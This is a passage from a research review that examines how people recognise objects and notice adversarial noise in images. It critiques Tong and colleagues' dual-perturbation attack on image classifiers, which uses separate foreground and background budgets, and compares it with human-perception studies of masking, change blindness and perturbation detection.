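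Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied it to photographs of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Forty-five students, in three equal groups, learned all the faces. One group then had to name the person, another to give the gender, and another to say whether the face was expressive. The researchers separated coarse from fine detail, opened holes at each level of detail, and adjusted the number of holes to keep people at 75% correct. On average, that took 33 bubbles for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. For each location they computed

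$$P = \frac{\text{correct trials with the location visible}}{\text{all trials with the location visible}}$$

A location that makes no difference ends up at about 0.75, and a useful one ends up higher. At the finest level of detail, the eyes, mouth and chin mattered for identity, one eye for gender, and the mouth for expression. All three groups saw the same faces, so the differences come from the task. The pixels people need to recognize the bird should likewise depend on whether the label is "bird" or the name of a species, although its object mask is the same for both.

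Murray and Gold (2004) argue that a law Gosselin and Schyns use to interpret these maps holds for linear observers, who respond to a weighted sum of the pixel values, but not in general. Someone who can judge a beak only when the eye is also visible for scale is not a linear observer, and a map of single locations could easily miss that dependence.

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest image fragments that people can still recognise. They started from ten greyscale pictures of different objects. Whenever people recognised a fragment, the researchers tested five reduced versions of it, each either cropped or lower in resolution. A fragment counted as minimal if it met the 50% recognition criterion and none of its five reduced versions did. About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 fragments with no time limit, and no one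 saw more than one fragment of the same picture.

Ullman and colleagues found that recognition fell sharply when a minimal fragment was reduced, by an average of 57 percentage points between the fragment and its least recognisable reduced version. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) compares such pairs and traces the loss to particular missing parts or relations between parts.

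The computer vision programs of the time did not show as large a drop in recognition. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* cites average drops of 71 points for people and 14 for the programs on the same fragments, using a slightly different measure. But the researchers had picked these fragments because human recognition fails on them, which biases the comparison.

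A photograph of a whole object can be changed more than a fragment can before people stop recognising the object. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What takes the brain so long*, explain that an object usually contains several minimal fragments, each recognisable on its own, so people can recognise it when part of it is hidden or distorted, although this takes them longer. With unlimited time, people recognised minimal fragments about as often as they recognised whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds. A test with brief exposures could therefore underestimate how recognisable an object is when a perturbation leaves only a small part of it intact.

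ClickMe is an online game that collects people's views about which parts of an image matter for recognising the object. In the version that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*, players saw an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and painted over the most informative parts. They scored more points the sooner a neural network recognised the object from the painted parts alone. They scored nothing if it took longer than seven seconds, as happened in 47% of rounds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. For animals they nearly always painted the face, and for vehicles they painted parts such as wheels and cockpits.

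ClickMe players may be wrong about what helps them, so Linsley and colleagues tested 120 other people, who had 550 milliseconds to say whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. Half saw the pixels that ClickMe maps ranked highest, and half saw those that ranked highest in Salicon, a dataset that estimates where people look when they have no task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 40% of the marked features visible, or 6% of all pixels, while the Salicon group reached its best only with the whole picture. This is good evidence that the parts of an image that attract attention differ from those people need to recognize an animal. However, the 6% figure applies to telling animals from other things, and naming a species could require quite different pixels.

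Classifiers also differ from people in which parts of an image they rely on. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that ClickMe maps from different people agree closely, but that the best-matching network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, explained only about half of the variance in the maps. More accurate networks matched the maps less well and used features such as background textures. Researchers still use ClickMe for such comparisons; *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) is one example.

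### Which of the bird's pixels change sides

The table applies each method to the imagined photograph, treating whatever the method picks out as "object". The entries are expectations, not measurements.

| Method | Beak | Wings and tail | Twig across the wing | Branch and shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful hand-drawn mask | object | object | background | background |
| GrabCut | object | object | depends on its colour | partly object if the colours match |
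| SAM 3, prompt "bird" | object | object | background | background |
| Salient-object detection | object | object | probably object | background |
| DeepGaze II with a cut-off | object | depends on the cut-off | depends on the cut-off | mostly background |
| Grad-CAM | object if the classifier used it | object if the classifier used them | object if its cell scores high | object if the classifier used them |
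| Bubbles, naming the species | object | background | background | background |
| Minimal images, label "bird" | in some fragments | in some fragments | in some fragments | mostly background |
| ClickMe, label "bird" | object | mostly background | background | background |

A bird's wings and tail are the parts that most often count as object under one method and background under another. They belong to the bird, but people may not need them to name it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same pattern for ClickMe maps in general, which stay mostly on the object but, unlike segmentation masks, favour its front or face. If an experimenter protects only the ClickMe region, heavy noise on the wings counts as a background change even though the wings are part of the bird.

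A test of Tong and colleagues' argument needs a mask of the object itself, because with one, the claim that people still recognise an object after large changes outside it could turn out to be false. If "background" instead means every pixel that people do not need in order to recognise the object, the claim is true almost by definition. Maps of the pixels people need are more useful afterwards, to explain why changing one part of the object did more harm than changing another.

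### Shadows, occluders and outlines

Even a careful person masking an object has to make some arbitrary decisions. A bird's shadow on a branch is not part of the bird, so a mask of the bird leaves it out, although it repeats some of the bird's shape. A reflection in water repeats much more, so a photo of a swan and its reflection has a second picture of a swan in its "background". People might still recognise a swan from the reflection after an attack had made the bird itself unrecognisable, and SAM 3 might return the reflection as another match for "swan".

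A twig in front of a bird is an occluder, an object that hides part of the one behind it. Its pixels are background, although they lie inside the bird's outline. An annotator working quickly may include the twig in the bird's polygon, which gives it the small perturbation budget meant for the bird. With an accurate mask, an attacker can change the twig a great deal, for instance by making it look like a stripe on the wing. If a striped wing marks another species, the bird could then look like that species even though none of its own pixels changed.

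Outlines raise a similar problem on a larger scale. A pixel at the edge of a feather often mixes the colour of the bird, $F$, with that of the sky, $B$:

$$z = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)B$$

GrabCut's border step estimates the opacity $\alpha$ of each pixel along the edge, but an attack with separate budgets for the object and the background still has to assign each pixel entirely to one or the other. This matters more in small images. A disc of 10,000 pixels has an edge about 354 pixels long, so a one-pixel-wide strip along it covers about 3.5% of the disc. If the photograph is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the strip covers about 25%. A bird has a longer outline than a disc of the same area, so the share is larger. Results on such small images therefore depend heavily on where the mask ends.

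IoU is not very sensitive to the errors that matter most. A mask that is one pixel too wide all around the disc still scores about 0.97. A mask that fits the bird perfectly except that it leaves out the whole beak scores higher, at 0.985, but it applies the large background budget to the one part that decides the species. An attacker could then blur or repaint the beak, and the experiment would count this as a background change that altered the bird's identity. Conversely, a mask that is too wide protects a strip of sky next to the bird, which makes background changes look safer than they are.

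A perfect mask does not solve this, because an outline is a difference between two sides. Suppose the bird is a silhouette at dusk, with a brightness of 60 against a sky of 80. An attacker can brighten the bird by up to its budget $\varepsilon_F$ and darken the sky by up to the background budget $\varepsilon_B$. If $d$ is the difference in brightness, the outline can disappear whenever

$$\varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_B \ge d$$

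With a budget of 4 for both the bird and the sky, the attacker can close a brightness gap of at most 8, so the bird remains visible. With a budget of 20 for the sky, the attacker can darken all of it to 60 and hide the bird without changing any of the bird's pixels. Darkening a few sky pixels at the tip of the beak would make the beak look longer, and the bird might then pass for the other species.

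A daylight photograph of a bird would be harder to spoil by changing the background along the outline, since the eye, plumage and other details inside it would survive. The risk is greatest for silhouettes, line drawings and labels that depend on the shape of one small part. An experimenter can check how much the outline matters by repeating the test with the mask a few pixels wider, so that it also protects the strip next to the object. If people then recognise the object much more often, the damage came from changes to the outline and not from the rest of the background.

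## The argument that background changes are harmless, and the attack built on it

The claim about bears and forests is one step in a longer argument. Tong and colleagues do not number the steps, but their case for a new kind of attack has four:

1. Viewers look most at regions whose features differ from their surroundings.
2. These salient regions carry the meaning of the object in the picture.
3. Corruption that destroys this meaning when it covers the salient regions leaves it intact when it covers the rest.
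4. An attacker can therefore use a larger perturbation budget on the rest without making the picture suspicious.

The first step comes from feature integration theory, an account of visual attention that Treisman and Gelade published in 1980. Tong and colleagues infer the second step from the first, reasoning that salient regions are more likely to hold the object's meaning because they catch more attention. They support the third with a figure and say they are positing the fourth. The first two steps are about where people look, while the figure is about an animal and its surroundings. These are different regions, which matters for the experiments.

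### Equal noise on the bears and on the forest

The figure shows the same photograph of bears unperturbed, with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 40/255 on only the background, and with a perturbation of the same budget on only the bears. That budget is ten times the usual one for ImageNet. The bears are still easy to recognize when the background is perturbed, but much harder to make out when the perturbation is on the bears themselves. The figure is from the paper's October 2020 revision. An earlier version illustrated the same point with a train and a budget of 60/255.

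Each figure illustrates the claim with one photograph at one budget, which is not enough to test it. Readers also see the clean copy first, so they already know what to look for in the other two.

"The same budget" is ambiguous as well. If an attacker changes each of $n$ values by at most $\varepsilon$, the ℓ2 size of the whole change is at most

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels whose object fills 20% of the frame. The object has about 30,106 values and the background about 120,422. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 40/255 is about 0.157, so the same ℓ∞ budget allows:

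- on the object, an ℓ2 size of $0.157 \times \sqrt{30{,}106} \approx 27$
- on the background, an ℓ2 size of $0.157 \times \sqrt{120{,}422} \approx 54$

The ratio between the two ℓ2 sizes depends only on the share $f$ of the image that the object fills:

$$\frac{\text{background}}{\text{object}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The object and the background can take equal ℓ2 change when the object fills half the frame. A larger object can take more than the background, about 1.22 times as much when it fills 60% of the frame.

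Tong and colleagues do not discuss this, but it doesn't weaken their figure for small objects. The background changes by twice as much in ℓ2 size, and the object is still recognisable. Halving the background noise to equalise the ℓ2 sizes would only make the object in that copy easier to recognise. Noise per pixel also seems the more sensible quantity to hold equal when testing whether noise hides something, because adding more forest with the same noise on it doesn't make the noise over any one tree denser. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the attack itself, where many of the reported budgets are ℓ2 sizes.

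### Two budgets and a salience term

The dual-perturbation attack needs two masks for an image $x$. The foreground mask $\mathcal F(x)$ is 1 at every foreground value and 0 elsewhere, and the background mask $\mathcal B(x)$ is the reverse. Multiplying a perturbation by a mask, entry by entry (written ∘), keeps the part inside that region and sets the rest to zero. In the revised version the attacker solves

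$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, S(x+\delta)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\circ\mathcal F(x)\|_p\le\varepsilon_F \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\circ\mathcal B(x)\|_p\le\varepsilon_B$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, as in PGD. $S$ measures how much predicted human attention stays on the foreground, and λ sets the weight given to $S$. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 3.0 and an $S$ of 0.60, while another gives a loss of 2.9 and an $S$ of 0.74. With λ = 1 the totals are 3.60 and 3.64, so the attacker chooses the second. With λ = 0.5 they are 3.30 and 3.27, so the attacker chooses the first. If λ is 0 and the two budgets are the same ℓ∞ size, the attack reduces to ordinary PGD.

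In the earlier version's ℓ∞ attack, the background budget was five times the foreground budget, for example 40/255 versus 8/255. In its ℓ2 attack, the ratio was five for the smallest images and fifteen for the others.

The search is a modified PGD:

1. Start at random. Draw one perturbation within $\varepsilon_F$ and another within $\varepsilon_B$, and use the first on the foreground and the second on the background.
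2. Split the current perturbation into its foreground and background parts.
3. Compute the gradient for the whole image and mask it, then move each part by its own step size, $\alpha_F$ or $\alpha_B$.
4. Project each part back within its own budget.
5. Merge the two parts by adding them, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a pixel on the bear and a pixel in the forest both have an original brightness of 120. Their budgets are 8 and 40, and each step is a quarter of the budget, so 2 and 10. The attack might start the bear pixel at 125 and raise it to 127 and then 129, which the projection lowers to the limit of 128. It might start the forest pixel at 135 and raise it to 145, 155 and then 165, which the projection lowers to the limit of 160.

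For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks all of the perturbation in a region by the same factor. If the background perturbation has grown to a length of 24 and its budget is 20, the attack multiplies every background entry by 20/24.

Tong and colleagues split the perturbation because the allowed set is no longer a simple ball and they expected a joint projection to be hard to compute. Since no pixel belongs to both regions, treating them separately loses nothing. Ordinary ℓ2 PGD divides the gradient by its total length, so a region with weak gradients hardly changes. The split attack divides each region's gradient by its own length, so the foreground gets a full step even when the background dominates the loss.

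### Drawing and scoring the foreground with DeepGaze II

In the revised version, the masks for two of the three datasets come from DeepGaze II, the gaze model. If $s_i$ is the density it predicts for pixel $i$, the foreground is every pixel whose density exceeds

$$t = 0.5\,(s_{\min} + s_{\max})$$

The foreground score is the share of the predicted density that falls on the foreground:

$$\mathrm{FS} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{foreground}} s_i$$

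In an image of ten pixels with densities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the threshold is half of 0.31, or 0.155. Three pixels exceed it, and their densities add up to a foreground score of 0.75. If an attack draws predicted gaze towards the other seven pixels, the densities of the first three might fall to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the score to 0.60. The λ term penalises the attacker for that drop.

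A high score on a clean image shows very little when the mask comes from the same model. The threshold puts the pixels with the highest density in the foreground, so the score must exceed the foreground's share of the pixels, wherever people would look. Here the score is 0.75 and the foreground's share is 0.30.

For the two datasets with larger images, the earlier version made its masks with an object detector, YOLOv3, which put a box around the labelled object. It used DeepGaze II only to score the masks. The boxes covered around 50–60% of the image and held close to 80% of the predicted gaze density on one dataset and more than 80% on the other. If a box covers 55% of the image and holds 80% of the density, a pixel inside it has on average about 3.3 times as much predicted gaze as a pixel outside. The boxes could have held a smaller share, so this result does support the idea that predicted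 gaze concentrates on objects.

### How the classifiers did

Both versions use small collections of images:

| Dataset | Image size | Masks in the earlier version | Masks in the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-6: trains, birds, cats, dogs, toilets and clocks | 32 × 32 | object outlines | object outlines |
| STL-10 (a seven-class subset in the earlier version) | 96 × 96 | YOLOv3 boxes | DeepGaze II with the threshold |
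| ImageNet-10: ten classes of animals and vehicles | 224 × 224 | YOLOv3 boxes | DeepGaze II with the threshold |

Segment-6 uses the outlines that come with the COCO photographs Tong and colleagues cropped it from. DeepGaze II does not work on images as small as those in Segment-6, so that dataset has neither a salience term nor a foreground score. In the revised version, the other two datasets have 100 test images each. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error on 100 images is 5 percentage points, so small differences between classifiers are uninformative.

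In 2020, the attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier adversarially trained with PGD to below 10%, using ℓ2 budgets of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background. Foreground scores on the attacked images mostly stayed above 0.9.

Tong and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. To attack it, they averaged the gradient over ten noisy copies at each step. The earlier version gives these accuracies for smoothing with 100 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. (STL-7 is the seven-class subset.)

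| Dataset and norm | No attack | Weaker attack (ε_F, ε_B) | Stronger attack (ε_F, ε_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-6, ℓ2 | 61.7% | 31.6% (0.25, 1.25) | 11.8% (0.5, 2.5) |
| STL-7, ℓ2 | 79.2% | 34.2% (0.5, 7.5) | 10.4% (1, 15) |
| ImageNet-10, ℓ2 | 93.2% | 34.6% (1, 15) | 11.3% (2, 30) |
| ImageNet-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 38.1% (4/255, 20/255) | 6.4% (8/255, 40/255) |

Doubling the smoothing noise on ImageNet-10 raised accuracy under the stronger ℓ2 attack from 11.3% to 15.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.2% to 87.2%.

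The proposed defence is adversarial training with the new attack in place of PGD. A variant, Mix-Dual, gives clean images half the weight in the loss, because pure adversarial training against strong attacks sometimes fails to converge. Compared with the two older defences, the new training improved accuracy under the dual-perturbation attack by up to 40%. This must mean percentage points, since a relative gain of 40% on a score below 10% would add less than four points. The improvement is far larger than the sampling error. Tong and colleagues report that the training reduced accuracy on clean images relatively little.

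The earlier version also tested the newly trained classifiers on attacks they had not trained for. Under ordinary ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2 on ImageNet-10, they were up to 10 points more accurate than the older defences. They were also more robust to ℓ∞ attacks after training only on ℓ2 ones. But at least one classifier, Mix-Dual trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, was fragile against another well-known ℓ2 attack on Segment-6. Still, training on heavy background noise did not generally ruin robustness to the usual small perturbations, which is useful to know even if the argument about human viewers turns out to be wrong.

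### What the low accuracies can be blamed on

It is tempting to read an accuracy below 10% as proof that robust classifiers depend on backgrounds, but a simpler explanation is that the attack makes much larger changes than the classifiers trained for. In the earlier version, the PGD-trained classifier for ImageNet-10 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The dual-perturbation attack with budgets of 2 and 30 allows an overall ℓ2 size of

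$$\sqrt{2^2 + 30^2} \approx 30.1$$

which is fifteen times as large. The PGD attacks that Tong and colleagues ran for comparison stopped at 4. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the threat model used in training the "source" and the one the classifier later faces the "target", and ask when robustness to the first carries over to a stronger second. A jump from 2 to 30 is an extreme case of such a mismatch.

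Neither version reports a test with the budgets swapped, with the large one on the foreground and the small one on the background. If accuracy collapsed just as badly, the size of the change would be the likely cause, while a smaller drop would point to the background. Neither version replaces the background perturbation with random noise of the same size either, which would show how much of the damage depends on the perturbation being adversarial.

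Perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can also look very different. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with an object covering 20% of it, a background ℓ2 budget of 20 spread evenly changes each value by about 15/255. The attacker could instead use the whole budget on 400 values, enough to turn a block of about 11 by 12 pixels from black to white. A viewer might tolerate the faint grain and wonder about the white block, but both changes satisfy the constraint.

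Tong and colleagues would presumably answer that the size of the change does not matter. Their threat model allows an attacker to make large changes to the background, so a defence that resists only small changes protects against the wrong set of changes. This is a fair reply if the third and fourth steps of the argument hold. The defence of training with the attack also depends on those steps, because if some background changes do alter what people see, the training teaches the classifier to ignore them.

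### Does attention carry the object's meaning?

The second step is the weakest inference, because the parts of an image that people look at differ from the parts they need to recognise an object, as the comparison of ClickMe and Salicon maps showed. People may even look most at something other than the labelled object. In a photograph of a bus with a person waving in front of it, the mask could easily centre on the person.

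In the revised version's experiments on STL-10 and ImageNet-10, the threshold gives the small budget to pixels with a high predicted gaze density and the large one to everything else, which can include a good part of the object. If a zebra's face lies above the threshold and its flank below it, an attack could overwrite the flank's stripes with heavy noise, and this would count as a background change. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from damage to objects, and the paper's figures can't show how much.

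Segment-6 avoids that problem because its masks follow the object. But its images are only 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error at the outline affects a large share of the object, and the objects are hard to make out to begin with. The earlier version's boxes err in the safer direction, since a box includes the whole object and some background in the corners. With those boxes the attack still brought randomised smoothing down to around 10%, so damage to unprotected parts of the object cannot explain all of the effect. (That assumes the boxes were accurate. Tong and colleagues had dropped the images in which YOLOv3 missed the object.)

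### A gaze model in place of viewers

The first step also creates a problem for the fourth. If people look at regions that differ from their surroundings, heavy noise in part of a forest should attract their gaze. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (Aberman, He and colleagues, 2021) lists colour, intensity, size, orientation, shape and spatial frequency (how fine or coarse a pattern is) among the differences that attract attention. Adversarial noise could change several of these at once. A perturbation might therefore draw attention to the background, even though the larger budget was justified by people paying less attention there.

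Tong and colleagues saw this difficulty in the earlier version of their paper. They found no statistically significant fall in foreground scores after attacks on robust classifiers, but they noted a "tangible decrease" on ImageNet-10 and concluded that unsuspicious attacks on robust classifiers are harder to make. They ended by asking whether some method could stop the background from gaining salience. The λ term in the revised version is meant to do this, and it works as measured by the foreground score.

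The attack uses DeepGaze II to draw the mask, to supply the term that the attacker maximises, and to produce the score that is supposed to show that viewers would still look at the foreground. This is a problem because some of the perturbations the attacker finds may score well by exploiting errors in the model.

Aberman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make distracting objects in photographs less conspicuous. They added noise to an image and optimised it until a gaze model predicted little attention in regions that had been salient. The model's predictions changed as intended, but the regions still looked salient. They explain that such models are trained on natural images and become unreliable on images unlike them. They then allowed only edits such as recolouring and warping, instead of changing pixel values freely, and checked the results by recording where people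 looked.

The λ term is open to the same failure. Because the densities sum to 1, raising the foreground's share means lowering the background's, and the attacker does this with additive noise. The parallel isn't exact, since Aberman and colleagues used a different gaze model, and Tong and colleagues limit the noise with budgets and use much of it to fool the classifier.

Those limits are probably too loose to prevent the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) made a gaze model called SalGAN predict roughly the map for one photograph when given another. No colour channel changed by more than 0.07 of the brightness range, or about 18/255, and they describe the change as too subtle for a person to notice. A background budget of 40/255 is more than twice that. The example did not involve DeepGaze II, but they report large drops in performance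 for five models with different architectures.

Scores from the earlier version are more trustworthy in this respect, because that attack had no λ term and was not designed to influence DeepGaze II. They were also lower, above 0.7 on STL-7 and close to 0.7 on ImageNet-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and 40/255. These scores may still be somewhat distorted, because Tong and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another, so it could also disturb the object classifier inside DeepGaze II.

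### From recognisable to unsuspicious

Even if the scores are right and people do keep looking at the bears, a score of 0.9 would still leave a tenth of their gaze for the forest. One glance at a patch of coloured grain may be enough to make them suspect that someone has edited the photograph. The score describes how people divide their attention, so it doesn't measure whether they can name the bears or whether they think the picture is genuine.

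The fourth step could be true in a weaker, comparative form. Noise on a bear's face may well look more suspicious than the same noise behind the bear, and Tong and colleagues posit only this at first. But the attack puts at least five times as much noise behind the bear, which could look more suspicious than a small amount on the face. Choosing the ratio would require measuring how quickly suspicion grows with the size of a change in each region. No such measurements support the ratios of 5, 10 and 15.

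Neither the paper nor its appendices report an experiment with human viewers. Tong and colleagues call their model a simple formalisation of one aspect of suspiciousness and acknowledge that there may be better ways to quantify it, but they don't answer the objection that they use a gaze model in place of people throughout. Their third step, that changes around the object leave it intact, is plausible for bears in a forest. The fourth is an open empirical question, and testing it would start with measuring how much noise people notice in each part of a picture.

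## Whether people notice a perturbation, and how that depends on its place

People can notice a perturbation and still recognise the object. Vision research has found that people are slow to notice changes in parts of a scene that don't interest them, which would make perturbations in the background harder to notice. But it has also found that noise is easiest to see on smooth surfaces, and many backgrounds are smooth.

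### Large changes that people fail to see

Change blindness is the failure to see a large change in a picture when something interrupts the view as the change happens. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, produced it by alternating a photograph with an altered copy. Each picture appeared twice in a row for 240 milliseconds, with an 80-millisecond blank screen after each appearance, so the scene changed every 640 milliseconds. Every change was large, with an object vanishing, moving or changing colour. Ten people watched 48 of these sequences for up to a minute each. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, which ruled out guessing.

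The researchers had measured interest by asking five other people to describe each scene briefly. An item was of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it and of marginal interest if none did. For example, a helicopter was central in one picture, and a railing behind some people was marginal in another.

With blank screens between the original and changed images, people took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to an item of central interest and 10.9 seconds for one of marginal interest, even though the marginal changes covered more than 20% more area. Some changes took 50 seconds to find. Without the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, with no significant difference between central and marginal items. A change normally produces a flicker of motion that draws the eye, but the blanks make the whole screen flicker and hide that signal, so viewers have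 to search the image, starting with the interesting things.

The marginal items were not hard to see. When a word on the screen always named the item that would change, people found both kinds of item much faster, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000), in *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, let people study each photograph for eight seconds beforehand, but this did not help them find the changes faster.

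This gives some support to the idea that people scrutinize backgrounds less, but being of marginal interest is not the same as being in the background. A coat button can be marginal although it belongs to the person in the picture, and a famous mountain behind a hiker may be the first thing people mention. The changes also differ from adversarial noise. A viewer has to attend to a railing to find that it has shifted, whereas noise over a whole forest is present wherever in the forest the viewer looks.

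Change blindness is of limited relevance to adversarial perturbations, mainly because someone who sees only the attacked picture has no original to compare it with. It matters more when people compare two pictures side by side, because moving the eyes from one to the other interrupts the view.

### Texture hides noise and smooth surfaces reveal it

In contrast masking, one pattern makes another harder to see. The classic experiments used gratings, stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, measured how much contrast people needed to detect a faint grating on top of another grating, whose contrast varied over a thousandfold range. In general, people need more contrast to see something on a patterned surface, so the same noise can be obvious on a white wall and invisible on gravel.

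The effect also varies within a photograph. *Visual masking in natural scenes* measured how strong a patch of noise had to be at each location in 30 photographs before people could detect it. The threshold depended on how complex, finely textured, sharp and bright that part of the picture was. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports similar measurements for colour distortions, where the thresholds correlated fairly strongly with local variance, edge density and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are).

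Engineers use such results to decide how much an image can be compressed before people notice. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* gives this formula for the contribution of contrast masking to the visibility threshold, where $c$ is the local variation in contrast:

$$CM = 0.115\cdot\frac{16\,c^{2.4}}{c^2+26^2}$$

For a fairly flat patch with $c = 5$, the formula gives about 0.12. For a busy one with $c = 60$ it gives about 8.0, or 64 times as much. The growth slows at high contrast, where doubling $c$ adds only about a third. (This is one component of the model, so the full threshold doesn't differ by a factor of 64.)

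Edges need separate treatment because a simple measure of variation would count them as busy. *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* explains that object boundaries have a simple, familiar structure and attract attention immediately, so people notice distortions there more easily. If an attack adds heavy noise right up to an animal's outline, people may therefore notice it there first.

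None of these properties depends on whether a pixel belongs to the labelled object:

| | Smooth, so noise shows | Textured, so noise hides |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a white car, a plate, a balloon | a bear's fur, a pineapple |
| Background | clear sky, a plain wall, calm water | forest, gravel, a crowd |

With a white car on gravel, Tong and colleagues' argument and masking are both reasons to put the noise in the background. With a bear against a clear sky they conflict, because the fur would hide noise that is visible in the sky. Tong and colleagues' own example, bears in front of a forest, suits their argument because leaves hide noise well. Even there, the background perturbation is plainly visible at 40/255, so masking only raises the level at which people notice the noise.

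The visibility of distortions other than noise can also depend on local content. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, people looked for a circular patch of a photograph that had been replaced by a synthetic texture, centred six degrees from the middle of their gaze. The patch was harder to see where the photograph resembled a texture than where it showed distinct things, since a scrambled patch of grass, for example, still looks like grass.

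### Attacks that hide in busy regions

If texture hides noise, an attacker should aim for texture and ignore the line between object and background. Researchers tested this in 2020, and explicitly preferred complex regions to the background as a hiding place. They measured complexity by the entropy of the grey values around each pixel:

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of nearby pixels with grey value $k$. A patch of a single grey has an entropy of 0, and one with 32 equally common greys has an entropy of 5. The attack changed only pixels whose surroundings had an entropy above a cut-off.

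The researchers made two attacked versions of each of 80 ImageNet photographs, one with noise allowed anywhere and one with noise only in the complex regions. Both versions had to make the classifier 99% certain of a chosen wrong label. Thirty-five people saw each original next to itself and next to each attacked version, for a total of 240 pairs. They viewed each pair for five seconds and then chose "identical" or "different".

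On average, people called the pairs identical less than half the time when the noise could be anywhere, and more than half the time when it was confined to complex regions. The difference was very large, about 2.3 standard deviations. The result is more impressive because an attack limited to fewer pixels generally has to change each one more.

People called an original image and its copy with hidden noise identical significantly less often than they did two images that really were identical. The researchers therefore went too far in concluding that people did not perceive the copies as different from the originals. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the noise's location from the effect of its area, because the hidden noise was in busier parts of the picture and covered less of it. A third version, with noise confined to a smooth area of the same size, would have separated the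 two.

Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, used a softer rule. Instead of forbidding changes to smooth areas, the attack made them expensive:

$$\mathrm{PL} = \frac{1}{N}\,\|(x_{\mathrm{adv}} - x)\circ M\|_2^2$$

The weight $M$ is 1 for smooth areas, 0.5 for texture and 0.3 for edges. Because the formula squares the weights, a change that counts as 1 in the sky counts as 0.25 in fur and 0.09 along an edge. Twenty-one volunteers compared 20 original images with two attacked versions of each, one made under this rule and one under the ordinary ℓ2 norm, and said which version looked closer to the original. They chose the weighted version in 52.1% of answers and the ordinary one in 16.9%, and could not decide in 31.0%.

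Quan's weights penalize noise least at edges, although the image-coding work suggests that people easily notice distortion there. The volunteers' preference doesn't show whether edges are a good place for noise, because all three weights applied at once and the benefit may have come entirely from keeping noise out of smooth areas.

Attackers can also confine a perturbation to a small patch and choose where to put it. *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 people with a machine-learning background picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs when the attack chose an inconspicuous place and pattern, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch attack. Both place and pattern differed between the attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of place. Participants could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% reflects how seldom they were confident enough to pick one. If they had been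 forced to choose, guessing would have scored 50%.

### How often people spot ordinary perturbations

The largest of these detection studies used perturbations spread over the whole picture. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people online to accompany a new training method. Participants first saw an unperturbed bird image next to a heavily perturbed one, then another next to a barely perturbed one. They then judged 50 images, made up of ten bird photographs, each shown clean and with perturbations at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

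People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they flagged a majority of the images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10. They flagged few images at 1/255, so the higher rates don't just reflect a habit of answering "perturbed", which people could have formed because 40 of the 50 images were perturbed.

The result for 8/255 looks very different in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, where half of the 50 images were clean. The figures are averages over ten groups of users:

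| Budget | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

The d′ values are approximate because they come from averaged percentages. At 16/255, people missed more than half of the perturbed images but hardly ever called a clean one perturbed. With the same d′ and an equal willingness to make either mistake, an observer would get about 82% of the images right. The participants got 70% because they were so reluctant to say "perturbed". Much of the 58% pass rate therefore reflects caution, and the perturbation was fairly visible.

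People flagged over 80% of perturbed images at 8/255 in one study and 27.4% in the other. The studies used different attacks, photographs, examples and proportions of clean images, and any of these could matter. Bird photographs often have a smooth, out-of-focus background, which would make noise easier to see, though neither study tested that. Even at the same budget, the choice of attack can greatly change how visible a perturbation is. In a second experiment in the 2026 paper, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only 30% from another. They were told that half of the images were clean, but all were perturbed, so these figures can be used to rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

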